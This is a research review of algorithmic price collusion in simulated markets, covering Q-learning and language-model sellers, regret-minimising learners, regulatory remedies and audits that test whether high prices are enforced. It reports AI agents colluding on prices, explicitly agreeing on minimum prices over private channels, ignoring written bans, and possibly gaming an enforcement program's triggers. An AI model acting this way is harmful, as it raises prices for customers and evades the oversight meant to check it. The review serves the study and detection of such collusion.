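Most of the experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers with similar products set prices at the same time, see what both charged, and repeat this for hundreds or even millions of periods. In the version that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave to LLM agents, seller 1 charges p₁, its rival charges p₂, and seller 1 sells

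q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units. It earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁, because each unit costs 1. The 2 is the quality of the products, and the 0.25 expresses how different they are. A smaller number would make more customers switch for a small difference in price. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand.

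The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, 1.47. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both products would charge. The formula gives these profits:

| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The last row shows the most profitable way to undercut a rival that charges the monopoly price. The sellers therefore face much the same choice as in a prisoner's dilemma, and they could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of about 0.4 or more, by the grim-trigger formula. Customers do worse at the monopoly price (second row), where only 73 in every 100 buy something, compared with about 94 at the competitive price.

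The collusion index places an observed price between the two benchmarks:

index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

A price of 1.70 gives an index of (1.70 − 1.47)/(1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.5. Many studies use profits instead of prices in the same formula. The two indices are usually similar, but they differ when sellers charge more than the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 2.40, the price index would be about 2 and the profit index about −0.2, because so many customers would have left. A low profit index can therefore mean either fierce competition or prices so high that they hurt the sellers too.

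### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sellers in this game see each other's prices. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members choose how much to produce but cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if another firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then all produce competitive quantities for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

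Suppose two firms each earn 3 per period when both restrict output and 1 when they compete, while a firm that cheats earns 5. The discount factor is 0.9. The price is low in 10% of periods when both firms restrict output and in 80% when one cheats. Competing for one period after each low price would not deter cheating, but competing for two would. The firms then restrict output for ten periods on average, compete for two, and start again. They spend a sixth of their time in a price war and average (10 × 3 + 2 × 1)/12 = 2.67 per period instead of 3.

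Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm can infer that a low price is due to weak demand. The firms must still respond to low prices by punishing one another, because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished. A price war therefore doesn't prove that a cartel has broken down.

A learning agent faces a harder problem than Green and Porter's firms, which at least know how demand behaves. Calvano and colleagues later found that Q-learning agents can still reach high prices when they monitor each other imperfectly (cited in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

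### Q-learning agents that do not know demand

This research starts from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, two Q-learning agents played the logit pricing game without knowing the demand formula. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered what both had charged in the previous period. Each agent's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible combinations of previous prices.

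The pricing agents settled on prices well above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to reward or punish each other. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that they typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

Q-learning agents took about a million periods to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, so what an agent learns about a price of 1.50 doesn't carry over to 1.51. Agents also cannot learn to collude while their rivals are choosing prices at random, because a random rival doesn't respond to them. Frick's own agents use neural networks that generalise from one price to nearby prices, and they could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods. But a learned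 punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of his tests.

### Why trial and error can favour high prices

One explanation is that the agents learn to retaliate. If a price cut tends to set off several periods of low prices, a Q-learning agent lowers its estimate of the payoff from cutting and stops cutting. Calvano and colleagues found that when one agent was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Separate tests are needed to tell whether such a response is real punishment.

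Other explanations involve no threat. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that agents can look collusive because they explored too little. Suppose a seller tries a price of 1.60 a few times early on, when its rival happens to be charging very little. The seller earns a poor profit, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from 1.60 and rarely tries that price again, even after the rival starts charging 1.90 and 1.60 would be very profitable.

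Errors in the two agents' estimates can also become linked, an effect that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Take the two sellers from the first section, who earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 5. If they tend to change prices at about the same time, each mostly charges the same price as its rival, so it estimates that the high price earns about 3 and the low price about 1. The high price then looks better, although the low price would earn more whatever the rival charged.

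An agent that knew the demand formula could avoid this mistake. After each period, it could calculate what every other price would have earned and update all its estimates together. The seller in the example would then compare 3 with 5 when its rival was high, and 0 with 1 when its rival was low. Lee reports that Asker and colleagues found that this design choice matters for whether prices end up competitive. Not knowing demand therefore helps keep prices high in these simulations.

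### Sellers that leave the rival's price out

Many commercial sellers estimate a demand curve instead of keeping a Q-learning table. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied what happens when they leave the rival's price out of it. In their main example, true demand is

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price + noise,

and there are no production costs. An "oblivious" seller fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, charges the price that looks best, and adds a small random change so that it keeps learning.

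The outcome depends on whether the two prices have moved together. If they have, the seller loses one unit of sales for each unit it adds to its price but regains 0.4 from the rival's matching increase. It sees sales fall by only 0.6, so its best price appears to be 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08, which is the price that maximises the sellers' joint revenue. If the prices have varied independently, the seller correctly estimates the effect of its own price on sales and treats the rival's average price as part of general demand. Both sellers then move towards the competitive price of 1.56.

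When the random changes shrank over time, runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price or in between. Sellers that kept experimenting at full strength reached the competitive price but continued to lose revenue on the experiments.

Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices can end up with high prices by accident, but this isn't a dependable way to collude. Wu and Zeevi show that a seller earns more by taking its rival's price into account, whatever the rival does. In their model, the only equilibrium is for every seller to do this, and prices then become competitive.

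### Learners that end up competing

Nisan and Zerah asked which learning rules make high prices impossible. They started with agents that minimise regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. One rule for doing this, multiplicative weights, gradually raises the probability of choosing prices that have done well. In their simulations, it reached the competitive price, as did a second standard rule.

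Low regret alone is not a guarantee, however. Nisan and Zerah prove that in a market where customers always buy from somebody, some regret-minimising agents reach arbitrarily high prices. A simpler market shows how this is possible. Production is free, one customer per period buys from the cheaper seller, and equal prices split the sale. Two sellers charge the same price as each other for 16 periods:

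| Price both sellers charge | Number of periods | Each seller's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 8 |

Each seller earns 24. If one of them had always charged just under 16, it would have won only the last sale and earned almost 16. It would also have earned almost 16 in total by always charging just under 8, which would have won two sales, or just under 4, 2 or 1. No fixed price would have earned more than 24, so neither seller has any regret, even though competition would have driven both prices to nearly zero.

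Internal regret is a stricter test that detects the missed gain. It measures how much more an agent would have earned if it had replaced one particular price with another every time it charged that price. In the period when both agents charged 16, a price just below that would have earned almost 16 instead of 8. Agents that minimise internal regret cannot keep passing up such gains.

They belong to a broader class that Nisan and Zerah call domination-avoiding. A price is empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in nearly every period so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to avoid such prices almost entirely. The class also includes fictitious play, in which an agent chooses its best reply to its rival's past behaviour, and multiplicative weights.

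Two such agents push each other's prices down step by step. In the logit game above, a seller never has a reason to charge more than about 1.80, even if its rival charges far more. Once both have learned this, 1.80 is the highest price either has to respond to, and anything above about 1.61 becomes a poor choice. The limit then falls to 1.53, 1.50 and 1.48, approaching 1.47. A similar process eliminates prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding agents spend almost all of their time near the competitive price in the long run.

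The theorem does not cover Q-learning agents because, unlike domination-avoiding agents, they can accept a price that consistently earns less now in exchange for more later. Memory of past prices does not explain the difference, since a domination-avoiding agent can keep a separate record for each recent pair of prices and still end up competing. Nisan and Zerah expect that the theorem will not apply to other sufficiently clever agents either.

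The theorem also does not determine how long prices take to fall. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The algorithms always reach the competitive price. In one example, each seller earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If only one seller cuts its price, it earns 9 and its rival earns −3. Cutting therefore gains a seller 1 when its rival's price is high and 2 when it is low, so a seller that cuts sooner gives its rival more reason to cut too. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a seller's most profitable rate is about 0.91. When cutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, each seller instead wants its algorithm to learn as fast as possible.

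### How the wording of a prompt changes prices

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with GPT-4, which needed no training in the market. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its production cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It did not receive the demand formula or any indication that its rival was a computer program.

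Every agent's instructions made long-run profit the top priority. One version added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. Under the second, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

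The agents already knew what the reminder about sales told them. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether a lower price usually increases sales, all of them said yes under both sets of instructions. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Their notes also suggest this, since agents given the first wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars.

To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to early periods and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This result is better evidence than the notes alone, which may not reflect how a model chose its price. But it doesn't show how much of the original effect came from this concern, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war by name.

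Telling agents to prefer early profit to later profit did not change average prices, though these agents wrote about price wars more often than agents given the same prompt without that instruction. In two-bidder auctions, reminding agents that lower bids bring higher profits led them to bid well below what the item was worth to them, while reminding them that higher bids win more often led them to bid almost its full value.

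In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, and the first wording. Prices were still high, averaging 1.79 (an index of about 0.7), while profit averaged 27.2 (an index of about 0.4). Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would earn more than 32 each, so the averages must combine quite different prices, including some that were too high or too unequal to be profitable.

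### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Sellers in a real market may differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the effects of such differences with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profits over a longer or shorter period. They also gave agents more or less access to rivals' past prices.

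| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

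The effect of patience fits the theory of repeated games but differs from Fish and colleagues' result, perhaps because an explicit short horizon is a clearer instruction than a general preference for early profit. The effect of missing data fits Green and Porter's account of firms that cannot see what their rivals do. Differences in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

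The rise from two to three sellers is harder to interpret, because the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive price can grow even if they get no closer to the monopoly price. In the logit market described above, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. This can't explain the sharp fall with four and five sellers. Economists would expect that fall, because each seller's share of the high profits shrinks while the gain from undercutting grows.

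### Markets that mix different language models

Lee placed four sellers in the logit market and varied which models ran them. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano, each its developer's cheapest, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 periods per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

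| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT row shows why one index isn't enough. The GPT agents' profit index is below the competitive level, yet their customers paid the highest prices of all. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations. The agents kept their prices close to their rivals', so market prices drifted toward those of whichever seller had last changed its price.

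Opening prices strongly influenced final prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. They then cut prices for about 30 periods, after which they made almost no further cuts. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at 3.00, the opening price, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A shared opening price and a habit of ending price cuts early could explain much of this pattern, even if the agents had not learned to threaten each other.

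Mixed markets were not less collusive on average than markets with one model. Lee's results suggest that adding Gemini raises the index and adding Claude lowers it, but after correcting for having tested seven mixtures, he finds no significant effect for any of them in his main test. The division of profits is clearer, with DeepSeek earning the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. A regulator that penalised only the seller that raised the price would therefore miss the sellers that gained most from the increase.

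### Sellers with and without a private channel

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

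Without direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. The evidence for collusion is weaker here than for the agents with a private channel, because competing sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price or the competitive level, which would distinguish collusion from competition.

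Messages make collusion much easier to recognise. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three sellers and three buyers traded in simulated auctions and could send messages. Models from several developers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. A separate model, o3, rated the evidence of illegal conduct at 7 out of 10 or higher in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 19% with Grok 3 Beta. These scores depend on o3's judgement, but the quoted messages leave little doubt about what the agents were proposing.

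### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. Frick reports that average margins rose gradually, by almost a third over about two years, when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. A general increase in costs or demand would not obviously explain this difference, so the study makes it plausible that interaction between the algorithms raised margins.

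The study by Assad and colleagues doesn't show how the algorithms raised margins. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought pricing software and had to infer this from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Frick points out that the timing doesn't match the Q-learning simulations. The stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds of learning would take more than a century. Frick's faster agents would still need nearly six years. The stations' software may have learned in some other way, or its owners may have adjusted it. The study is therefore evidence that margins were higher where competing stations used algorithms, but not that the stations' software worked like Calvano and colleagues' agents.

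### Bans, fines and hidden prices

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with rules enforced by software. Its two firms sold two goods and chose quantities instead of prices, and each firm could make a different good more cheaply. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, so that each mostly makes one good and leaves the other to its rival.

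In the enforced version, a program checked each round for signs of division. A firm could receive a warning, then a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. It could earn back its good standing, and it received a notice of its status every round. As with fines on people, collusion is no longer profitable once p × S is at least as large as the extra profit from it, where p is the chance that the program catches a violation and S is the expected penalty.

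The study ran 90 simulations under each set of rules and sorted the results into tiers from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The table shows the average tier, with the share of severe runs in the last row.

| Agents | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
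| All six combinations, three of them mixed | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made little difference overall, and the GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Enforcement, by contrast, reduced market division in all six combinations. Firms did not always obey even when they knew about the penalties: 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or other sanction, and the program imposed 427 fines in total.

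The tiers measure how far firms specialise and how concentrated each good's sales are, and the enforcement program checks for much the same things. Firms that learned to avoid the program's triggers would therefore score well even if customers gained nothing. A divided market also doesn't always have high prices. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used as their model, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The demand formula gives a price of 57.50 for those quantities, below the competitive benchmark of 63.33. Firms' profits fell by about 16% under enforcement, but fines accounted for part of that drop.

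A written instruction may work better in other settings. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents in their pricing game responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. The two studies used different markets and different wording, and small changes in a prompt can change prices considerably, so neither result settles whether such instructions work in general.

Designers can build a penalty against collusion into the learning rule of Q-learning agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a study by Chica and colleagues in which agents lost points whenever their price was above the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Sellers that all charged the same high price would incur no penalty, so it probably works by discouraging agents from being the first to raise prices.

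Regulators can also limit what sellers know about one another. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping, where the European Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that hiding past prices from some sellers could have a similar effect. But in Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers need their rivals' prices to estimate demand correctly. If all of them lose access to those prices and experiment too little, prices may settle anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels.

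Penalising an agent may also fail because, as Idowu and colleagues note, a developer could change it slightly and release it under a new name with a clean record. Fining the company that runs the agent would avoid this problem, but the company may have told the agent only to maximise profit.

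## Testing whether high prices are enforced

Suppose two sellers in the logit market both charge 1.80. Customers pay the same whether or not the sellers would retaliate against a price cut. The sellers may have reached this price because they learned to threaten each other, explored too little, or estimated demand without their rival's price. These cases differ in how the sellers would respond to a cut, which can't be observed in a stable market because neither seller cuts its price.

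### Harm or enforcement

Researchers disagree about whether a high price alone counts as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses "collusion" when agents earn more than in the one-period equilibrium and a third party, such as their customers, does worse. Many economists require more. In Joseph Harrington's definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. Defining collusion as harmful coordination leaves open whether two sellers that never react to each other are coordinating.

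The case for looking only at harm is that a rule against threats would miss some high prices. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that prices can stay close to the monopoly level although neither seller threatens the other. A small invented example shows how. Production is free, and each period one customer, who will pay at most 10, buys from the cheaper seller. Seller B ignores everything seller A does. It charges 10 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. Seller A uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find its most profitable price:

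| Seller A's price | How often A sells | A's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 5 | Always | about 5 |
| Just under 10 | When B charges 10 (51%) | about 5.1 |

A therefore learns to charge just under 10. B makes the other 49% of the sales at a price of 5, and customers pay about 7.50 on average, whereas competition would have driven the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for every learning algorithm that minimises regret. They can guarantee only small fractions of the monopoly price, but their numerical results suggest at least 74%. If A uses a stricter kind of learning algorithm, B can choose its probabilities so that neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. This is compatible with Nisan and Zerah's theorem because the theorem applies only when both sellers learn.

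Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that such prices are uncompetitive but not collusive, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit. Seller A responds as any good pricing algorithm should to a fixed pattern of demand, so only B is behaving uncompetitively. He adds that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller like B from one that simply prices badly, and must regulate both kinds to ensure competitive prices. The disagreement is therefore more about what to call collusion than about whether to act. A survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), also notes that collusion law currently focuses on explicit agreements, but that a regulator may still want to limit the harm from high prices.

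One reason to define collusion by enforcement is that the right remedy depends on whether high prices are enforced. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a cartel held together by punishment needs a different response from prices that are high because agents misread their market. A new prompt or different training may correct a misreading. Enforcement also matters to a seller that tries to compete, who faces retaliation only if the high price is enforced. And a definition based on price alone would count incompetence as collusion. Lee's four GPT agents charged the highest prices in his experiment but earned less than they would have under competition. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model that produces cartel prices even after closing every channel through which the sellers could collude.

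### Forcing a price cut

A forced-deviation test provides evidence about enforcement. In the version that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning agents, it works like this:

1. Two agents play until their prices settle.
2. The researcher makes one agent cut its price for a single period, after which it returns to its own policy.
3. The researcher records how the rival's price changes in the following periods.
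4. The researcher compares the first agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

If high prices are enforced, the rival should respond to a forced price cut by lowering its own price, and the forced cut should lose money overall. But some response is normal even without a threat. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut has a response of 1 per unit. Tran and Yu calculate that a rival interested only in the current period's profit would respond by about 0.4 per unit, lowering its price to about 1.74, because its best price falls when the other seller charges less. Only a larger response suggests punishment.

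Calvano and colleagues interpreted the rival's price cut and the gradual return to high prices as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

### An audit of 1,024 Q-learning pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market, with 15 possible prices and a discount factor of 0.95. They then stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. The average collusion index was about 0.67. The basic test gave the familiar result, with the rival cutting its price in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after about five periods on average.

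They next forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, which can now sell more at its old price. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, before the pair recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already reported the same reaction. It shows that the agents are not responding specifically to being undercut. It doesn't rule out enforcement, because a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price could produce the same reaction.

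The return to high prices is also weak evidence of enforcement. An agent's price depends only on the last pair of prices, and there are 225 such pairs. Once the policies are fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually repeat itself. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 starting points led to the same price or cycle of prices, so these agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even agents with random tables returned in about 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average instead of 5.

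A return to high prices from any starting point doesn't distinguish punishment from other explanations, because agents that punish and then forgive would also return. For example, two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift get back to mutual cooperation whatever each did in the last round.

Another check paired each agent with a scripted grim-trigger seller that started at a high price. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four periods and lost the high price permanently. Agents that had learned in general that undercutting is punished would have avoided this. Their tables were large enough to hold such a strategy, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write working punishment rules into tables of the same size.

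### Changing the partners

They also paired agents from separate training runs, as cross-play does for Hanabi players. With learning still off, the average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random pairings. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each agent had learned how to behave with one particular partner.

The original pairs may still have had a punishment scheme, because two agents with different conventions for punishing and forgiving could also fail to collude with each other, much as Hanabi players with different hint codes fail to cooperate. But a regulator should be careful about generalizing from a high price between two agents that trained together, since both may be unable to collude with anyone else.

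Changing partners is also not a lasting remedy if the agents keep learning. In Calvano and colleagues' re-pairing experiment, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

### One cut or the best sequence of cuts

Whether an agent profits from cutting the high price depends on what it does after its first cut. In 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), the one-period cut lost money. On average, it gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards, for a net loss of 0.173.

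To find the most profitable deviation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held the partner's policy fixed. The other agent then faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 situations, and a computer can find the sequence of prices that earns the most given the partner's reactions. That sequence increased discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have earned more.

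An invented example shows how a seller can deter a rival from making one price cut but not a series of them. Two sellers each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each seller charges the high price unless the other undercut it in the last period.

| What seller A does | A's earnings, period by period | Average |
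|---|---|---|
| Keeps the high price | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 3 |
| Cuts once, then follows the rule again | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 2.5 |
| Stays low for good | 5, 2, 5, 2 … | 3.5 |

If A cuts its price once, the sellers then take turns undercutting each other, and A does worse than if it had kept its price high. If A keeps its price low, B punishes it every other period but keeps returning to the high price, which A can exploit. A test that forces one cut and then returns control to A's old policy would not show that A can exploit B by staying low.

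Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents' prices stay high because neither agent tries profitable deviations after exploration ends. They reran the audit on five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stricter stopping rule, and the best deviation still gained 10.4%. The smaller gain suggests that longer training makes the policies harder to exploit, though five pairs are too few to measure the change precisely.

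The result matters for remedies that target punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* treats the policies of colluding Q-learning agents as an implicit penal code, which consists of a high-price path and a punishment for each agent that leaves it. The paper proposes removing the punishments. If agents keep prices high because they have stopped trying alternatives, this may not be enough to lower them.

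### Cloned markets, placebos and new currencies

Language models are harder to test because they choose their words partly at random. A rival that cuts its price after a forced deviation might have done so anyway. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and force a price cut in one copy but not the other. Both copies use the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, so the models should answer identically until the cut changes what they read.

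With no forced price cut, the copies gave identical answers in 94–98% of calls to models on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't always return the same output for the same seed. The lower agreement makes the OpenAI estimates noisier but doesn't bias them towards finding punishment.

The audit has three further parts:

- **Placebos** are agents that cannot collude, such as one told that only the current period's profit counts. If they produce the same outcome as ordinary agents, the outcome is not evidence of collusion.
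- **Changes of unit** multiply all prices and costs by ten. Every equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps the same index, so an index that moves points to a fixed rule about numbers.
- **Positive controls** are agents known to punish, which the test should catch. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer a cut with one period at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

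One trained model had learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, a markup that happened to suit only one currency unit. When the cost is 1, it charges 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47, and the index is 0.06. When the unit changes so that the same cost is written as 10, the model charges 10.50, far below the competitive price of 14.73, and the index drops to −0.94.

### Who punishes and who only looks as if they do

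Tran and Yu trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which made answers that led to higher profits more likely. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against one of three rivals: copies of itself, a tit-for-tat seller that repeated the model's last price, or a cheater. The cheater undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods unless the model deterred it with a costly price war. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price. In most of these markets, a rival that maximised only its current profit would have cut its own price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit of the forced cut.

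| Sellers | Price index | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against the cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

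The Q-learning agents and Qwen3-8B were tested with the price cut that would earn the most in one period, and the others with a 10% cut. A cut that loses money doesn't prove that the rival punished it. The sellers in the second row were already near the competitive price, where a 10% cut loses money even if the rival ignores it.

Models trained against tit-for-tat and models trained against the cheater both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so they could not be told apart by their prices or profits. But the models trained against tit-for-tat had only learned to avoid being punished, and they ignored a price cut by a copy of themselves. The models trained against the cheater had learned to match its prices, so they also matched their copy's cuts.

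This enforcement was weak and varied between training runs. Of nine runs against the cheater, seven produced pairs that kept prices high, and four of those made a 10% cut unprofitable. In the first run's market, cuts of up to 5% were profitable and a 20% cut was unprofitable. A 10% cut comes close to breaking even, since it gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit at once and being copied costs 0.434 in the next period. If the two copies keep taking turns at the lower price, the cut loses money only when 0.434δ exceeds 0.395, which requires δ above 0.91. The result can also depend on the length of the test. At δ = 0.95, such a cut loses 0.18 if the exchange continues forever but gains 0.20 over nine periods, because the agent that cut first has the lower price in five of them.

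None of the models learned to deter the cheater with a price war, although doing so would have been profitable. They rarely tried price wars, so training had little to reinforce. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into a tenth of the model's responses to cheating, the model learned to wage them, but in three of four runs its copies did so only in situations like those in training.

Of the nine prompted models tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It fully matched a 10% cut, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of those sessions with the same history and written plans, and told the model to care only about the current period. Its response fell to 0.40, about the level expected from a seller with no interest in the future. Most of the other models' high prices came from fixed numerical habits. For Qwen3-8B, our earlier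 example, multiplying the currency by ten lowered the index from 1.86 to 0.98.

Other kinds of evidence for punishment proved unreliable. Several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Fish and colleagues had also cited a statistical link between an agent's price and its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found a link about twice as strong in a placebo, a version of gpt-oss-20b with no incentive to consider the future.

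Placebo tests also showed that Q-learning agents in a simulated asset market only appeared to be colluding. Traders who know what the asset is worth earn more jointly if each of them trades less. The agents' trading moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one agent traded more, its rival didn't react and the deviation was profitable. Agents that valued only the current period, and so couldn't be deterred by future punishment, traded even less. Random price movements had made some large orders look unprofitable, and the agents had stopped trying them.

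### Why the two audits disagree

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learning agents in the pricing game punish price cuts, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find no punishment mechanism in such agents. Their measurements mostly agree, however. In both audits, the rival responds strongly to a price cut, a one-period cut loses money, and the rival also lowers its price after a forced price increase.

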